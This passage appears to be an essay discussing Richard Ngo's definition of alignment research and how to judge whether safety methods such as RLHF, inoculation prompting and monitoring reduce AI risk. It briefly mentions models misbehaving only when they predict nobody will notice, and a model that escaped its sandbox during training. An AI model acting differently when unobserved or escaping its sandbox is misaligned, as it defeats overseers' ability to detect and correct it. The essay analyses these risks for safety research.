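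Ngo thinks alignment research should focus on a model's worst behaviour rather than its average performance. The worst behaviour may be rare, and may occur only when the model predicts that nobody will notice. Ngo also thinks the research should try to understand the model's cognition, not just describe or shape its behaviour. Ngo compares most machine learning researchers to the behaviourist psychologists of the 1950s, who studied how animals responded to rewards but avoided explaining what went on in the animals' minds.

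Research with both properties is at the alignment end of Ngo's spectrum, and engineering that improves average performance is at the capabilities end. Much other work is neither alignment nor capabilities research, because it improves only narrow applications. Ordinary RLHF would probably be closer to the capabilities end, since it mainly rewards better answers to typical prompts. ARC's attempt to estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe from a network's structure fits the definition of alignment research much better.

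One reader preferred to define alignment research by its goal, since researchers can know their own motives more easily than they can predict the long-term effects of their work. Ngo objected that, under this definition, we could read all of someone's interpretability papers and still not know whether the papers were alignment research. He also thought that people fascinated by a subject often make its most important discoveries, whatever their other motives.

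An advantage of Ngo's definition is that researchers can apply it before anyone uses their work, but it doesn't cover whether anyone will. Ngo agreed that researchers should also consider how feasible a project is, and we could add that they should consider who might adopt the results.

### What would count as good influence

A method has a good influence if using it makes the risk from AI lower than it would otherwise be. The comparison includes indirect effects, such as developers building AI sooner, trusting it more or losing their lead to someone less careful.

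To judge the effect of research on a safety method, we have to compare what happened with what developers would have done without that research. Without the early research on RLHF, they would still have trained GPT-3 further before selling it, probably to imitate good answers, and would probably have adopted RLHF a few years later. The net effect of the early research could therefore be small, and it isn't clear whether it was good or bad.

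The case for inoculation prompting is stronger, because it reduces misbehaviour and does little to speed up AI progress or disadvantage the developers who use it. OpenAI lost a training run because of its monitoring, but without monitoring it might have kept training a model that had escaped its sandbox.

A method can meet this standard without working on superhuman AI or being widely used. A monitor that will be useless in three years can still prevent an accident this year, as long as the company stops relying on it in time. And a safeguard that one company would never have built without outside research may do more good than one that every company was going to adopt anyway.
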